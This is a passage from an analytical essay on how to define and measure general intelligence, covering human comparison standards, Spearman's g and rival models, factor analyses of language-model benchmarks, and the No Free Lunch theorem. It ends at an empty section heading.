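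Burnell and colleagues chose these ten faculties from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any one of them will probably fail at some real-world task that most people can do. This is a better reason for including a faculty than its presence in a textbook, because the hypothesis can be tested. They say that most of the testing has yet to be done, and that good benchmarks are missing for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

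Evaluators give the system a broad set of private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, and then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. The published profiles are of hypothetical systems, so they don't yet show how any real model compares.

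If the faculty scores aren't combined into a total, nobody has to decide how much attention counts relative to reasoning. Some weighting remains within each faculty, because its task results have to be combined into one score. Reaching a verdict from the profile also requires a rule. The paper's examples are a system below the human median on at least one faculty, one above it on all ten, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten. Under a rule that requires all ten, the outcome depends on the weakest faculty, so a machine can't make up for bad social cognition with brilliant reasoning.

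### Which human?

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three hidden parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort.

The typical adult is a natural choice. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a 2025 forum post, argues that people who require AGI to do anything any human can do are unknowingly asking for a genius, because human abilities vary so much. One commenter replied that people with unusual abilities do the interesting things humanity does, and that years of warnings about AGI referred to something much more capable than an average person. Another pointed out that most people don't know the rules of chess, and suggested using the median person after a month's training in the task as the standard. That seems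 fairer than testing untrained people, but it makes the standard depend on how well people learn as well as on what they know.

Even a median standard excludes most people if it applies to many abilities at once. By definition, only half of a sample is above the median on any one faculty. If scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, the share of people above the median on all ten would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{1024},$$

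or about one person in a thousand. Scores on mental tests tend to rise and fall together, so the true share is probably a good deal higher, but it can't be more than half. A machine that just clears the median on every faculty is therefore more evenly capable than most of the people it is supposed to resemble.

The percentiles in Morris and colleagues' paper set a higher standard than they appear to, because the comparison on each task includes only adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. For reading Sanskrit, it would mean people who have studied the language. If a test covered 100 specialised skills and even very accomplished people had only 20 of them, a machine at the 50th percentile on most of the skills would be rated only "Competent", yet no human could get that rating.

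The most demanding human standard is the best expert in each field. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* lists a definition that requires a machine to beat the smartest humans at all cognitive skills. No one person meets this standard, because the smartest mathematician and the smartest novelist are different people, so it compares the machine with humanity's combined abilities. *A Definition of AGI* rejects such a "superhuman aggregate" and compares machines with one well-educated adult. But a score of 100 requires mastering everything in its test battery, which the paper distinguishes from merely having a college degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short.

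Tools complicate all of these comparisons. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat internet search as a workaround that can hide a bad memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because separating them from the model is becoming impractical, though they admit this is a bit like concluding that a person with a calculator has become more intelligent. They ask that people in the comparison get the same tools. Morris and colleagues leave the question open, suggesting that the answer may depend on the task. For example, it may be fair to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety features.

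GPT-5's published scores show how much these choices matter. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing tests for lacking robust human comparisons, so suppose for illustration that a typical adult would get 5 marks on each of the ten abilities. Suppose also that a search tool would stop GPT-5 from making things up. GPT-5 would then gain the four marks for accuracy that it missed in memory retrieval, raising that score from 4 to 8.

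| Standard | What GPT-5 needs | What it has | General? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-educated adult | 100 marks in total | 57 | No |
| Typical adult, on the total | More than 50 marks | 57 | Yes |
| Typical adult, on most abilities | At least 5 marks on six abilities | Five abilities | No |
| The same, with search for the machine only | At least 5 marks on six abilities | Six abilities | Yes |
| Typical adult, on every ability | At least 5 marks on all ten | Five abilities | No |

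If the typical adult can also search and gains the same four marks, the adult's score for memory retrieval rises to 9, and GPT-5 is back to five abilities. This battery can't be used to compare GPT-5 with the best experts. GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics, but the questions stop at calculus, so the score doesn't distinguish a good student from a Fields medallist.

A comparison with humans is well defined if it specifies the sample of people, the tasks and the tools, as Burnell and colleagues propose. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, therefore goes a little too far in concluding from the variety of human cultures, educations and tools that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and can't define anything. But Majumdar is right that there is no canonical choice of sample, tasks or tools.

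### Free of wages, but not of people

If wages changed overnight, GPT-5 would still score 57 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, and a machine would still beat the same percentage of Burnell and colleagues' volunteers, so both standards are independent of the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Morris and colleagues' standard is less clearly independent, because they would choose tasks partly for their economic value. If employers stopped needing a task, and nobody valued it for any other reason, it would presumably drop off the list.

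Wages can also influence the standard indirectly, through schools. If schools replaced calculus with programming because employers wanted programmers, a well-educated adult would know different things, and a test based on such adults would eventually change. This connection is much weaker than the Charter's, since neither definition refers to paid work.

None of these standards is independent of human interests. *A Definition of AGI* gives reading and writing as many marks as on-the-spot reasoning, and one of its sample general-knowledge questions is about who is president of the United States. The paper acknowledges that its examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. Translation would fix part of this, but it wouldn't help with an intelligent species that had never invented writing. Burnell and colleagues point out that some AI systems already have a sense people lack: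 lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They expect later versions of their framework to include such abilities, but for now it gives no credit for a machine's lidar or a bat's echolocation.

Defenders of the human standard argue that people are, in the words of Hendrycks and his co-authors, "the only existing example of general intelligence", and that researchers have spent decades working out how to test them. If we want to recognise a second example, it makes sense to study the first. Burnell and colleagues add that matching all of human cognition would itself be a historic milestone, though they accept that some parts of it may be irrelevant to machines.

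This is a good reason to start with people. If people have general intelligence (some researchers deny even that), then a machine that can do everything they can has it too. But a machine that can't might still have it, because a single example can't show which of its features are essential. French's islanders knew that seagulls fly, but they would have been wrong to conclude that bats don't. A machine that scores low on tests designed for people may lack generality, or it may have a kind that the tests don't cover.

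French suspected that AI researchers needed a theory of intelligence more than another test. He suggested describing general intelligence by capacities such as forming categories, learning new concepts and adapting old ones to a new environment. These capacities can be described without mentioning people, although someone would still have to decide which concepts and environments to try.

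## Is there a general factor behind test scores?

Hendrycks and his co-authors had to choose ten abilities and decide how much each one counted. It would be better if these choices could come from evidence. If people who do well at one mental task also tend to do well at very different ones, the pattern in their scores might show that they have a general ability and how strongly each task depends on it. A general ability would explain why some tasks "come bundled together".

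### Spearman's finding

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman found such a pattern in schoolchildren. He compared boys at a preparatory school on their exam results in four subjects, their musical ability and how finely they could tell two tones apart. The table shows how strongly each pair of measures correlated. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.

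| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and some are surprising. For example, musical ability correlated more strongly with success in classics than with the ability to tell tones apart. Spearman concluded that different intellectual activities correlate because they all depend, to different degrees, on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He did not try to work out what this function was, and he left open whether there was only one.

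The simplest version of Spearman's idea is the one-factor model. If we measure each score in standard deviations above or below the average, a person's score on test $i$ is

$$z_i=\lambda_i g+e_i,$$

where $g$ is the person's standing on the general factor, $\lambda_i$ is the test's *loading* on that factor, and $e_i$ covers everything peculiar to the test, including luck. If these peculiar parts have nothing to do with $g$ or with each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

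$$r_{ij}=\lambda_i\lambda_j.$$

A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a puzzle test with a loading of 0.6 should therefore correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The square of a loading is the share of the variance in scores that $g$ accounts for, which is 64 per cent for vocabulary and 36 per cent for puzzles.

The single-factor model can be proved wrong. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. If the model is right, multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other should give the same product each time. For Spearman's four school subjects, the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which is fairly close for a sample of a few dozen boys.

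Psychologists have since found positive correlations between test scores in many populations and with many sets of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the case for *g*. The first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of it. Independently constructed sets of tests have produced versions of *g* that correlate with each other above 0.95. *g* also predicts school results, job performance and health. Because tests have more in common than *g* alone, psychologists now usually describe a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it and narrow ones at the bottom.

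Correlations between mental tests don't prove that people have a single ability that causes them. The general factor calculated from those correlations still looks like a promising way to define general intelligence, because the definition would cover mental tests and weight each one by its loading on the factor, without any reference to wages.

### Correlations without a general ability

Thomson (1916) made this point with dice in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*. Someone throws an even number of dice and records the total, then rethrows half of them and records the new total of all the dice. Over many repetitions, the two totals correlate at one half, because half the dice keep their values from the first throw.

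Thomson then invented ten "tests" using 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each and 36 towards several, but never more than five of the ten. He and his students threw all the dice 36 times to represent a class of 36 boys. The boys' "marks" passed Spearman's statistical check for a general factor, although Thomson had built the tests without one.

In Thomson's later sampling model, the mind has a large number of independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Suppose there are 1,000 elements and two tests draw on 500 each. About 250 elements will be common to both tests, so the scores correlate at about 250/500 = 0.5, even though a person who is strong in one element is no more likely to be strong in another. If the tests draw on fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of $N$ elements, the expected correlation is

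$$r=\frac{p_1p_2N}{\sqrt{p_1N\,p_2N}}=\sqrt{p_1p_2}.$$

A test that draws on 64 per cent of the elements and one that draws on 36 per cent therefore correlate at 0.48, as the vocabulary and puzzle tests did. The square root of each fraction is equivalent to a loading. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, concluded that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they give very different accounts of how the brain works.

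Tredoux (2025), who defends Spearman, replies that an element that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has only cut *g* into "a gaggle of little gs". This is a good reply to the random version of Thomson's model, but it doesn't work against his 1916 dice, because none of them counted towards more than half of the tests. Thomson accepted, though, that he had not arranged those dice at random. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction. He claimed that Spearman's calculations could not show whether it existed.

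Two other defenders of *g*, Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, raised empirical objections to sampling. They argued that some very narrow tests have high loadings, when a narrow test should draw on few elements. They also pointed out that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards often correlate only modestly, even though the tasks are very similar. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) report these objections in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, but doubt that the findings are robust.

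They prefer another explanation, *mutualism*, in which abilities help each other to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated arguments, and following arguments helps the child to learn more words. They borrow an equation from ecology:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=a_ix_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right)+a_i\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{M_{ij}x_ix_j}{K_i}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the present level of ability $i$, $a_i$ is its growth rate, and $K_i$ is the limit it would reach by itself, which depends on genes and environment. $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. The limits for different abilities are unrelated, so nobody starts out with a general advantage.

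With just two abilities that help each other equally, growth stops when $x_1=K_1+Mx_2$ and $x_2=K_2+Mx_1$. If the two limits vary independently and by the same amount, solving these equations gives a correlation between the adult abilities of

$$r=\frac{2M}{1+M^2}.$$

When $M$ is 0.25, the correlation is 0.47, almost the same as before, but now it comes from development. Van der Maas and colleagues note that, for any number of abilities, a mutualism model with equal interactions implies exactly the same pattern of scores as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

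Researchers therefore can't separate these explanations by testing people once, but they can by following people over time. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit and colleagues (2017) studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with better vocabularies made larger gains in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning made larger gains in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a *g* theory did. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8. These studies are better evidence than more correlations from a single round of testing, but they cover only two abilities, which could help each other and also have a common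 cause. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that *g*, sampling and mutualism may all play a part.

Process overlap theory, which the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed, is closer to Thomson's model. Some mental processes are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others are executive processes, which control attention while someone works on a problem. A verbal test and a spatial test need different specific processes but many of the same executive ones, so their scores correlate. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that an IQ score is an index of several specific abilities and does not reflect an underlying general one.

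Van der Maas and colleagues use thermometers to explain the difference between a common cause and a summary. If the readings on several thermometers rise together, the temperature is causing all of them to rise. An economic index summarises many figures, but it doesn't cause any company to succeed. On Kovacs and Conway's view, *g* is like the index because it summarises test scores but doesn't cause them.

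It is less clear that executive processes are what the tests have in common. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, looked for them in tasks that required people to suppress a response, switch between rules or clear their working memory. In their data, the general factors moderately related to intelligence reflected processing speed. Supporters of *g* have a similar problem, since researchers have not agreed on what *g* is after a century of work.

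### What *g* depends on

The size of the correlations depends on who takes the tests. Spearman discovered this in another group of children, where intelligence and sensory discrimination had a correlation of −0.25. It became +0.41 after he corrected for measurement error and the children's ages. He also knew of results from Columbia University that fitted his theory less well, which he attributed to university students putting most of their effort into the subjects they have chosen. He thought one had to test pupils who were all studying the same things to find the natural correlations.

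Suppose each test score is the sum of a general part and a part specific to that test, and both parts have the same variance across a population. Any two tests then correlate at 0.5. If a school selects pupils so strictly that the variance of the general part falls to a quarter of its original value, the correlation among its pupils is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If everyone had the same general ability, however high, the tests would not correlate at all and factor analysis would find no general factor.

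A large general factor in a population doesn't show that any of its members has broad abilities, because *g* summarises how the members differ, not how many kinds of task any one of them can do. For example, a batch of pocket calculators with different amounts of damage would probably show strong correlations between addition, multiplication and square roots. Factor analysis would then find a large general factor, even though no calculator in the batch could do anything but arithmetic.

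*g* also depends on which tests psychologists include. Suppose that scores for processing invoices, finding a way through a maze and continuing a number sequence all correlate at 0.4. Each task then has a third of the weight in the first principal component. If we add a payslip test that correlates at 0.9 with invoices and at 0.4 with the other two, the two clerical tasks together have about 58 per cent of the weight. This increase results from someone's decision to divide clerical work into two tests. The high correlations between versions of *g* from different test batteries suggest that such decisions matter less when the batteries are large and varied, although someone still has to decide what counts as varied.

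Chollet argues that human interests restrict the choice of tests from the start. Psychologists include only tasks that people can do, because a test that everyone failed would be pointless. They then validate the tests by checking whether scores predict things people value, such as success at school. What people count as intelligent also varies between cultures. Spearman expected his methods to provide a rational basis for public examinations, including those for choosing people to command troops or administer provinces.

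Calculating *g* doesn't require wage data, so a general factor is independent of the economy in that sense. But one of the main reasons to take it seriously as a measure of intelligence is that it predicts job performance. If employers began to need very different abilities, everyone's *g* score on an existing battery would stay the same, but psychologists would have less reason to use that battery. The economy can therefore affect which tests stay in use, and human interests also affect this, even where nobody is paid.

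### The comparison with physical fitness

Even if *g* is a real ability, it may be general only by human standards. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. If we tested people on sprinting, marathon running, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, we should expect the results to correlate. Factor analysis would find a general factor of fitness, and some of its causes, such as lung capacity, would be real. But a fit person would die on the surface of Venus or in interstellar space. The tests cover only a small part of what a body could conceivably do, and people chose them because human bodies can do them.

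Chollet thinks human intelligence is similar. It extends far beyond the problems our ancestors faced, since people can play the piano and do linear algebra, but it has limits. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than they would by always going to the farthest remaining point. They are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and effectively unable to do it in four. An intelligence test made up of such problems might well produce a different ranking of people, or no useful ranking because almost everyone would fail.

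The comparison shows that a factor common to all the tests in a battery need not extend to tasks outside it, though this doesn't mean that *g* is an illusion. No analysis of the scores can establish how far the factor extends beyond the battery.

### Other animals

A general factor found only in humans might reflect schooling or the habits of people who write tests. Krakauer cites a 2003 study by Matzel and colleagues as evidence for *g* in mice, which have no schooling. He also cites a 2017 survey by Burkart and colleagues for the debate about general intelligence in many other species. The same question about correlation and causation arises with animals. Mice that learn one task quickly might learn others quickly because of a general ability, or because the tasks share requirements, such as staying calm in an unfamiliar place.

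A general factor in mice would make it more plausible that *g* is a feature of animal minds and not a product of human culture. But it would not put mice and humans on the same scale, because a mouse's score would be relative only to other mice, on tasks that mice can do.

### Language models

Researchers have also applied factor analysis to language models, treating the models as test takers and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) as the tests. The early results differed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Burnell and others analysed 29 models and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found one dominant factor that accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor "achievement"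 rather than "intelligence" because they found little evidence that the models could solve new problems.

Later analyses have mostly found a dominant factor too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with scores on at least eight of them, and estimated the missing scores from similar cases. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models and ten benchmarks, and all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76. Krakauer collected data on 39 models, 19 of which had scores on all five of his core benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge.

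| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance on the main factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | At least 8 scores each | Created since 2023 | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Most of these percentages are higher than the 40 to 60 per cent typical of people, but this doesn't mean that language models are more general, because the percentage depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component accounts for 75 per cent of the variance with two tests, 60 per cent with five and 54 per cent with twelve. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and warned that aggregate scores of this kind also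 contain substantial measurement noise.

The choice of models to compare matters even more than the choice of people did for Spearman. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. A general factor among models from 2020 to 2025 could largely reflect newer models being better, much as one among children aged 5 to 15 would largely reflect age. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date from each benchmark, the main component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Progress over time therefore explains some of the pattern but not most of it.

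Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as companies have built models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released from September 2024. But the later group had only four models, and with so few, the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated. Krakauer therefore treats the result as provisional.

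His other evidence for specialisation is that, after he removed the general factor from the five core benchmarks, the remaining parts of the scores had an average correlation of −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same figure. The general score was close to a plain average of the five benchmarks, so a model that was above its own average on one had to be below it on others. If the five benchmarks vary equally, this makes the average correlation −0.25. The more informative result is that, in the remaining parts, hard mathematics grouped with hard science, and simple arithmetic problems grouped with coding.

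Epoch AI also found a second, weaker component, which was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working through tasks as agents but poor at vision and, apparently, mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". This suggests that a company's priorities can influence the factors, an influence with no close parallel in Spearman's school.

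Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the main factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one, since one company's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

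If the contingent explanation is right, the general factor in language models partly reflects what customers will pay for, so it has an economic cause even though it is defined without reference to the economy. Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual that no company has trained its models for. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

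## Can any mind be general if no method is best at everything?

If Epoch AI's "deep" explanation is right, one ability helps language models with tasks that seem to have little in common. But the *No Free Lunch theorem*, a mathematical result from the 1990s, suggests that no ability can help with everything. According to the theorem, every method of searching or learning does equally well on average over all possible problems. Some researchers use it to argue that general intelligence is impossible.

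### The theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the theorem for search. Suppose there is a finite set of places $X$ to look in, and each place has one value from a finite set $Y$. A problem is a function $f$ that gives every place a value, so there are $|Y|^{|X|}$ possible problems. A search method picks a place, finds its value, and uses everything found so far to pick the next place, never trying the same one twice. After $m$ looks it has a list of values, $v=(v_1,\dots,v_m)$. The theorem states that for any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$, and any list $v$,

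$$\sum_f P(v\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(v\mid f,m,a_2),$$

where $P(v\mid f,m,a)$ is the probability that method $a$ produces the list $v$ on problem $f$. Any score that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for every method.

A counting argument shows why. The first place that a method tries has the value $v_1$ in a fraction $1/|Y|$ of all problems. This leaves the values of the other places open, so whichever new place the method tries next has the value $v_2$ in $1/|Y|$ of the remaining problems. After $m$ looks, $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ problems fit the values $v_1, \ldots, v_m$, whichever places the method chose. If a method chooses at random, averaging over its choices gives the same number. Averaged over all possible landscapes, someone looking for the highest point would therefore do as well by always walking downhill as by always walking uphill.

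A related theorem covers learning from examples. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a simple version. The smallest interesting case has three inputs, A, B and C, each labelled "yes" or "no". A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C.

| Labels of A and B | Possible labels of C | Learner that repeats B's label | Learner that reverses B's label |
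|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | yes or no | yes | no |
| yes, no | yes or no | no | yes |
| no, yes | yes or no | yes | no |
| no, no | yes or no | no | yes |

There are eight possible problems, two for each row. Each learner is right about one problem in each row and wrong about the other, so it is right about four of the eight. Any other rule would also be right about four. With ten possible labels instead of two, every rule would be right only one time in ten.

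Two methods with equal averages can still differ on individual problems. For example, when all three labels are "yes", the first learner succeeds and the second fails. Wolpert and Macready add that one method might beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose to it narrowly on many. The theorem rules out a method that does at least as well as another on every possible problem and better on some. This applies to specialists as much as to generalists, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a mind has to be narrow.

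### Why the average matters

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the assumption behind the theorem with the colour of the sky. If every sequence of colours is equally likely, then even after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue, which almost nobody believes.

For search, the result holds under a somewhat weaker assumption. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the exact condition, which Igel and Toussaint had proved earlier. Two problems must be equally likely whenever they differ only in where their values are placed. Suppose one of three boxes contains a prize. If the prize is equally likely to be in any of them, every order of search finds it in two looks on average. If it is in the first box half the time and in each of the others a quarter of the time, starting with the first box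 reduces the average to 1.75.

This weaker assumption isn't enough to make prediction hopeless. Anyone who knows there is exactly one prize and has opened two of the boxes can work out what is in the third. Prediction is hopeless only if the labels already seen give no information about the next one.

Chollet replies to the theorem that the actual world has structure, and that our universe, with its particular laws of physics, is itself a specialised environment. But Wolpert and Macready had already noted that the existence of structure alone is no reason to prefer one method. The methods tie again if we average over every possible kind of structure, so to prefer one we have to specify which structure we expect.

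### Learning when simple patterns are more likely

A uniform average over all problems gives nearly all the weight to those with no pattern to find. According to a bound in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), at most one in 524,288 strings of 0s and 1s has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Computer scientists have therefore studied one alternative weighting that favors simplicity, giving more weight to problems that a short program can generate.

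Lattimore and Hutter proved that learning can beat chance under this distribution. Suppose a learner has seen all but a few labels, and every label so far is "yes". The pattern "always yes" is so simple that its probability stays above some fixed level however many inputs there are, while the probability of each pattern with a "no" among the remaining labels shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The learner should therefore predict "yes" in this case, and it can do at least as well as chance in the others. The advantage is small, and Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

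They also give an example in which a preference for simplicity fails. Each of the 16 four-digit binary numbers is labelled with its first digit. A learner that sees only the eight numbers beginning with 0 will probably settle on the rule "always 0" and get the other eight wrong. If someone had chosen the examples by tossing a coin, the learner would very likely have found the right rule.

Search benefits even less. Everitt and colleagues proved that some methods do better than others under the simplicity-weighted distribution once there are enough places to look, but that the expected number of looks still grows in proportion to the number of places. This is because some simple problems are hard. If one place in a million has a prize, about 20 bits can describe its location, but finding it takes about 500,000 looks on average. They caution against too much pessimism, because the constants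 in their bounds may be tiny and methods could still differ a great deal in practice.

Goldblum and colleagues showed that trained neural networks can greatly compress the labels in many real data sets, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random. They also turned tables about airline delays and clicks on web pages into images and fed them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned patterns that carried over to new data, although the tables had no spatial structure. Language models preferred simple number sequences even before any training. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) measures the drawback of such a preference on small yes-or-no functions. The networks beat chance on the simpler functions, but their average accuracy over all functions is still one half.

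These experiments suggest that one learner can do well in many domains because the domains have something in common. They don't show that the whole universe is like this. People collected the data sets, presumably because they expected to find patterns in them. Data about airline delays, for example, reflect human concerns as well as nature.

### Are people general?

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta. LeCun had said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human generality is "simply an illusion". Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

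LeCun and three co-authors then set out the case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world. We find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, is good only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that beats him. Many animals can do things we can't do well, such as echolocation. On this view, we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

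Goldfeder and colleagues also accuse their opponents of circularity, for defining generality by what humans do and then presenting humans as the best example of it. This is a fair complaint about human standards, but the chess example is weaker because it concerns how skilled someone is rather than how broad their abilities are. Someone who has learned chess, cooking and algebra has broad abilities even if a different machine is better at each. They can reply that no amount of training would bring a person up to the machine's level, but that only means people count as general at a low threshold and not at a high one, which is true of any system with limits.

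Goldfeder and colleagues argue against definitions that claim true generality by citing the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no algorithm works best for every problem. But a general system doesn't have to be the best at anything. A family doctor is a generalist despite knowing less about hearts than a cardiologist.

Goldfeder and colleagues have another argument that doesn't need the theorem. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This would be decisive if every task had to be learned separately, but some skills are useful in many tasks, as arithmetic is in carpentry, cooking and accounting. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but point out that it can hurt when the tasks compete for capacity. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks.

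### What people could learn with unlimited time

Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, the idealised computers that can run any program, and Hassabis argues that such a system can in principle learn "anything computable" given enough time, memory and data.

This argument from universal computation proves less than it seems to. With enough paper and patience, a person can carry out the steps of any program by hand. An old laptop can also run any program if someone keeps adding memory, but nobody calls the laptop generally intelligent. Running a program is much easier than discovering it from examples.

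No computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits so far, there is a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. A computer can generate this sequence by running the program and reversing its predictions, so the pattern is computable, yet the program gets every digit wrong however much data it has. If a brain is a Turing machine that makes definite predictions, it would also get every digit of some computable sequence wrong. Hassabis could still make the more modest claim that people can learn any computable task if somebody teaches them the right procedure.

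The physicist David Deutsch gives a different argument for human universality in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that has an explanation. If an explanation is too long to remember or too slow to work through, people can add memory and speed with paper and computers. If some explanations were beyond us for any deeper reason, Deutsch thinks we would have to regard part of the world as inexplicable, which is much like believing in the supernatural. His argument doesn't imply that a laptop is a universal explainer, because he thinks that creating explanations takes a special kind of program, which ordinary computers don't have.

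No failure could count against Deutsch's view, because whenever people can't explain something, he can say that they haven't found the explanation yet. The view also covers only what has an explanation. Most of the problems in the No Free Lunch theorem's uniform average have no explanation beyond a list of their values, so Deutsch can accept the theorem without giving up his claim.

### Routes and four-dimensional boxes

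Chollet's evidence about routes and shapes tests the dispute better than chess does. People are good at finding the shortest route and bad at finding the longest, though the two problems are mathematically very close. If we subtract every distance from the same large number, the longest round trip becomes the shortest one. A mind equally good at all problems of this form would do both equally well, but people don't. Chollet argues that we solve the shortest-route problem by perception, using brain systems that evolved for navigating in two dimensions.

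This supports LeCun's view of what people can do quickly and without help. But people also came up with a simple rule for finding the longest route that works better than their own attempts, which is to always go to the farthest remaining point, and anyone with a ruler can follow it. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional box, but a schoolchild can calculate that one measuring 2 by 3 by 4 by 5 holds 120 four-dimensional unit cubes. Chollet agrees that people become more general when they pool their efforts or use tools, but considers the gain incremental and still well short of universality.

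The phrase "given enough time" can also hide enormous differences. There are about 60,000 trillion round trips through 20 points. A person who checked one every second would need nearly two billion years to find the longest, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need nearly two years. A definition that allows unlimited time would treat them as equals, because both can do it in principle. A useful definition has to specify how much time and which tools a mind may use. People look quite specialised when they have an afternoon and no tools, but much less so when they have libraries, computers and several generations.

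Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar point about feasibility, replying that with finite time, memory and attention we can handle "only a tiny sliver" of possible problems. But measuring the sliver by counting problems weights them all equally, as the uniform average does. By that measure, the sliver is tiny for every finite system, including a bat, a person and any machine we could build, so the measure can't distinguish a specialist from a generalist.

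### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

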